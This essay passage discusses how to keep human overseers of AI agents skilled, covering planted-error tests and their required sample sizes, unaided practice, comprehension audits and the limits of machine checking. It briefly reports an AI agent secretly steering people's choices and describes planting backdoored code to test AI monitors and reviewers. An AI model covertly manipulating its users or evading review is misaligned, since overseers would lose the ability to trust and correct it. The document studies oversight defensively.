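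In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a skill that matters in practice. It doesn't show that planted errors maintain the skill, because every screener saw the images and there was no comparison group.

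The planted errors have to be hard enough that judges miss some of them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that when screeners caught nearly all the planted images, their scores did little to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. They also found that individual cabin-baggage screeners' alarm rates on bags without a planted threat ranged from 0% to 19%. A fair test must therefore also include cases known to be harmless, to measure false alarms.

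Good errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors planted in research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too easy to be a useful test, and making harder errors required deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden backdoor, and report how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun testing their monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The same method could test whether managers reject flawed proposals from AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues give reason to worry that managers might not, citing a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

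Tests with planted errors probably overstate reviewers' skill. People may take more care when they suspect a test, and whoever writes the errors can only include kinds they have thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that training on human feedback leaves an AI with the kinds of error that people don't spot. Real mistakes that reviewers missed and someone found later would make a harder, more realistic test. A company that plants errors must remove them all afterwards, or the test could leave a backdoor in its product.

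### How many planted errors are enough?

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78% (by the Wilson method). The reviewer might be missing well over half of all errors or fewer than a quarter.

Detecting a decline takes many more. Suppose the company wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen from 60% to 45% after a year of working with AI. The number of planted errors needed in each period is about

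*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The company therefore needs about 170 errors before and 170 equally difficult ones after. With only 20 in each period, it would detect the fall about one time in six.

Anthropic's reported pace is 50 human reviews a week. At that pace, a company that planted errors in 3% of reviews, the same share the European airport used for its bags, would need more than two years to plant 170 errors. Planting them in 10% of reviews would take 34 weeks, but reviewers might come to expect them. The company could find out sooner whether a team is getting worse by pooling its members' results, but it wouldn't know which members need help.

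Comparing individual judges also requires many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

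### Working without AI at intervals

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, either as an exercise or by alternating between doing the same job with and without AI. This recommendation follows directly from Bainbridge's argument. A programmer who reviews AI-written code, for example, might spend one day a week writing and debugging code alone. Regular tests on those days would show whether unaided skill is falling.

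The evidence that periodic work without AI keeps judges skilled is weak. Mitchell and colleagues support rotation with a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems, but they report no test with people who oversee AI agents. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, occasional unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. But those were ordinary working days, without the feedback that a training exercise could provide.

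Working without AI also lowers accuracy when the AI is good. If a clinic with the Swedish breast-screening trial's detection rates switched its AI off one day in ten, it would find about seven fewer of every 1,000 cancers. It could avoid this by having radiologists practise unaided on old scans whose outcomes it already knows. This would take only the radiologists' time, and the clinic could check their answers against the known outcomes.

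Unaided practice is harder to arrange when people can't do the work at all. People can't keep up the skill of designing experiments that only a superhuman AI could design, but they might still practise checking parts of those experiments.

### Examining people on the work they approve

A researcher at an AI company who directs a team of AI agents may put the agents' results into a new model without understanding them. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposed an oral examination to detect this. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They then call in the people responsible for it at short notice and question them for up to about ninety minutes.

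Those people may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. Together, they must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They only need to be familiar with the results, and they don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model, which nobody fully understands. The auditors check whether this understanding existed when the team approved the work, so cramming for the audit shouldn't count.

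If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures lead to tougher measures, such as withdrawing a unit's authority to release anything. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for failing, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

Auditors can sample the work because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A proposed pilot of 22 audits would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff. Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 hours of auditors' time and seven hours of staff time.

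No company has run the pilot yet. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This suggests that expecting an audit might itself make people more careful.

The paper also presents evidence from code changes at 224 organisations with open AI projects that human review is becoming sparser. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. But the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before, that increase alone would lower the rate to about 35%, so they may be working as hard as ever but have too much code to read.

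A team might pass an audit by explaining a program's design perfectly and still miss a planted bug, so a company would need to test both skills. Auditors could also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access, so the proposal favours external auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

### Other supports for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single measure is enough. Their other suggestions have had little testing on people who oversee AI agents:

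| Suggestion | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ask questions before approval, such as what evidence would change the overseer's mind | In a related experiment, asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance |
| Let overseers choose when to see the AI's answer | The chess players with a help button used it more and more |
| Track how long reviews take and how often people reject the AI's work | No test reported with overseers of agents |
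| Check whether the AI's writing becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires | New proposal, untested |
| Enforce breaks and share long tasks between several people | Based on research into fatigue, not agent oversight |
| Keep people who benefit from approval out of the overseer's role | No test reported |

A company can easily track how often a reviewer rejects an AI's work, but a falling rate may mean either that the reviewer has grown careless or that the AI has improved. The company can distinguish the two by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing carefully. Rewarding accuracy could help, though bonuses alone did little in experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues.

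### When a machine can check the work

All these measures take time and money, and some people would argue that human skill isn't worth preserving where a machine can do the checking. Their best example is the Riemann hypothesis proof, whose 17 million lines only a computer could check. Another is OpenAI's machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, one person would need at least 3,500 years to read the text its agents generated, so better-trained human checkers would have made no difference.

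People still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean matched what mathematicians meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly one half. Suppose someone had accidentally written a statement that covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1. The function is never zero there, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even though it had no bearing on the actual hypothesis.

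This reduces the human task from checking millions of lines to checking a short statement and the definitions behind it. People no longer need the skill to check the proof itself, but the skill to check the statement becomes more important, and it requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean's language well. Today's specialists learned the mathematics by doing it themselves. If AI takes over that work, their successors may lack the experience to notice a subtle mistake in a statement.

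A program like Lean can't settle most oversight questions, because nobody can write down exactly what a right answer would be. There is no formal definition of a good research plan or a safe AI model. Even a precise question may depend on facts about the world that logic alone can't establish, such as whether a new drug damages the liver.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls such research tasks "fuzzy" and predicts that AI will make systematic errors on them that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. Adding a second AI as a reviewer doesn't solve the problem because, unlike Lean, which applies fixed rules, it may share the first AI's blind spots.

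Machines can check only part of the work in many tasks. A company can test whether a program gives the right output for certain inputs, but in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the faults that the automatic check didn't detect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting machines check whatever needs no judgement, so that people can concentrate on the rest. That is a sensible use of people's time, but it leaves them with the hardest cases, and beginners normally learn on easy ones.
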